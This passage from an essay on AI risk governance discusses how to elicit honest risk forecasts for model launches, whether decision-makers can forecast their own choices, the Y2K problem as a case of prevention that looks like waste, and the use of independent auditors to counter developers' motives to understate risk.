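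This method is hard to apply to catastrophic choices. If a launch carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and a pause 2 per cent, a 1 per cent chance of launching against the advice adds 0.18 percentage points of risk, solely to give forecasters a reason to be honest. A developer could reduce that to 0.0018 points by launching against the advice only once in 10,000 times, but it would then have to multiply forecasters' scores by 10,000 in those rare cases. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, note that small probabilities make forecasters' rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to very large losses.

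Forecasters also have to believe that the developer would launch the model if the random draw required it. A chief executive would probably refuse to release a model that everyone considered too dangerous, and any regulator would want her to refuse. If forecasters expect her to refuse, the method no longer gives them a reason to be honest. Developers could still randomise small choices, such as which internal projects get a stricter monitor first.

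Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasters against other evidence that will become available whatever the decision, such as a signal that the decision-maker keeps private until the forecasts are in. For example, a developer could ask forecasters to predict the results of a safety test it has run but not disclosed. Similarly, the result of the randomised virology trial did not depend on what anyone did with the forecasts of how novices would perform. But good forecasts of a test's results are useful only if those results are a good guide to the harm.

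Rubi Hudson also suggests making forecasters compete, in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). If each forecaster is rewarded only for the difference between its score and its rival's, it gains nothing by steering the developer towards a choice whose outcome is easy to predict, because the rival can predict it just as easily. This may work well for forecasters with similar information, but it can't correct an error they share.

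### Can people forecast their own decisions?

To work out how likely harm is overall, a developer that gives one forecast for each action also needs the probability that it will pause. If that probability is 70 per cent, and the risk is 2 per cent with a pause and 20 per cent without, the overall risk is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20, or 7.4 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether people can assign such a probability to a choice they are still making.

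Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of rational choice should contain no probabilities for the agent's own options. Isaac Levi later defended a similar view with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. On Levi's account, a person who is deciding has to treat every option as open. If she were certain that she would choose rationally, and knew which option was rational, she would give the others a probability of zero and have nothing left to decide.

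Another argument concerns bets, which many philosophers use to define subjective probability. Someone who accepts a bet at nine to one on rain seems to think the chance of rain is at least 10 per cent. Suppose a chief executive is offered the same odds on her own decision to pause, when launching is worth $5 million more to her. If the bet pays $9 million for a pause, she will take it and then pause. If it pays $9, she will ignore it and launch. Her response depends on the size of the prize instead of the odds, so the bet doesn't measure a probability. Spohn and Levi add that she doesn't need a probability for her own decision, because she can choose by comparing what each option would lead to.

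Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not rule out self-prediction. A bet that changes what someone will do is a bad way to measure the probability she assigns to doing it, but that doesn't show she has no such probability. Alan Hájek went further in a 2016 article titled *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Other people can assign probabilities to what a person will do, and she often has the same evidence as they do, or more. It would be odd if she had an opinion about her choice before deliberating, lost it while deliberating and got it back afterwards.

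Hájek and Rabinowicz seem to be right that an agent can assign probabilities to its current choice, but Spohn and Levi are right that a developer can decide without them. On either view, the developer can estimate the risk with a pause and the risk without one. Spohn and Levi object only to probabilities for an agent's current choice, so a board can also forecast what its chief executive, a rival or its own successors will do. An investor or a government that wants the overall figure of 7.4 per cent can estimate the probability of a pause itself.

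A developer that publishes only the overall figure leaves out the most useful information, which is how much the risk depends on what the developer does. The same 7.4 per cent could come from a developer whose risk is 7.4 per cent whatever it does, in which case a pause would waste time.

### Prevention that looks like waste

People judge a decision by what happens afterward. If a developer pauses and nothing goes wrong, the pause may have prevented a disaster, or there may never have been any danger, and in either case the money spent on it looks wasted.

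The best-known case is the year-2000 computer problem. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several years finding and repairing the fault, and the US Department of Commerce put the cost in the United States alone at about $100 billion. When the new year came, very little went wrong, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the money was well spent.

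The sceptics point to countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which spent much less and had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary and that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever failed.

Defenders reply that the fault was real. Programmers found it in many working systems and could reproduce the failures by setting the clocks forward. Some faults they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000, and 154 of them received incorrect assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Countries that did little to fix the fault also depended less on old custom-built programs, and benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers had already made to their products.

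Suppose someone in 1999 thought the Y2K bug was equally likely to be a serious or a trivial danger. If a serious danger with good repairs would lead to a quiet new year 95 per cent of the time, and a trivial danger 99 per cent of the time, then a quiet new year would lower this person's probability of a serious danger only from 50 to 49 per cent.

The unprepared countries are much more informative. If a serious danger would have left them quiet only 30 per cent of the time, their quiet new year lowers the probability that the danger was serious to 23 per cent. But if imported repairs protected them well enough to raise that 30 per cent to 70, the probability falls only to 41 per cent. So the dispute is mostly about how fair a comparison those countries were. Most plausibly, repairs to banks, hospitals and other essential systems were worth making, and a good part of the remaining money was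 wasted.

Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 will be even harder to judge. If 2027 passes without a serious accident or misuse, we will learn almost nothing from that about whether the delay was worthwhile. Developers that did less on similar models could serve as a comparison group, like the unprepared countries, though they may have copied Anthropic's safeguards or built less capable models. The delay's defenders could also cite faults that staff repaired during those weeks, if Anthropic can show what would have happened without the repairs.

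Decision-makers have a reason to neglect prevention because its success is hard to judge. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saves about $15 in later damage. Shareholders may likewise fail to reward a chief executive who delays a model, because they see the lost revenue but not the accident that didn't happen. If the company wrote down both forecasts and the evidence for them before the decision, a board could later judge whether the choice was sensible given what people knew at the time.

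### Developers that grade themselves

All of this assumes that a developer wants an accurate forecast. A developer that has promised to pause if it estimates the risk at 10 per cent has a motive to estimate 9. If the true risk is 20 per cent, there is still an 80 per cent chance that no harm occurs, and the low estimate will then look reasonable.

A developer can also have reasons to publish a high risk estimate. A high estimate makes its product sound powerful and can encourage rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford to follow. A developer's published risk rating could therefore be too high or too low, although most of the immediate commercial pressure is towards a low one.

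Giving forecasters a stake in the result only partly solves this problem. Boeken and colleagues describe a scheme that pays forecasters according to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, which gives them every reason to recommend the best choice. Employees who own shares in their company are in roughly that position. But judging a choice by how well it turns out for the company leaves out most of the harm to everyone else. A forecaster paid this way can also recommend the right action while giving the wrong probability. A bonus for accuracy can correct the probability for the action taken, if the bonus is too small to affect which action is chosen.

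The best evidence on outside assessors comes from Gujarat, India, where the state's environmental regulator required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories in that group reduced their pollution.

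An AI regulator could copy most of that system. Assessors whom developers neither choose nor pay could repeat safety tests, check that safeguards are switched on and count incidents. But nobody can check a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe by measuring it again, as an inspector can with smoke from a chimney. Independence removes the developer's motive to understate the risk, but it doesn't provide the data needed to tell whether the estimate is right.

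Outside assessors have their own motives. They will be blamed if they approve a model that later causes a disaster, but few people will ever learn that a pause was unnecessary, so assessors may tend to overstate the danger. Their forecasts can also be self-defeating, as a developer's can. If an outside estimate above 10 per cent triggers a pause, the threshold example works out as before, and the regulator should ask the assessor for one estimate with the pause and one without.

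If several assessors use the same tests supplied by the developer, they will probably reach similar figures, and a regulator could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy.
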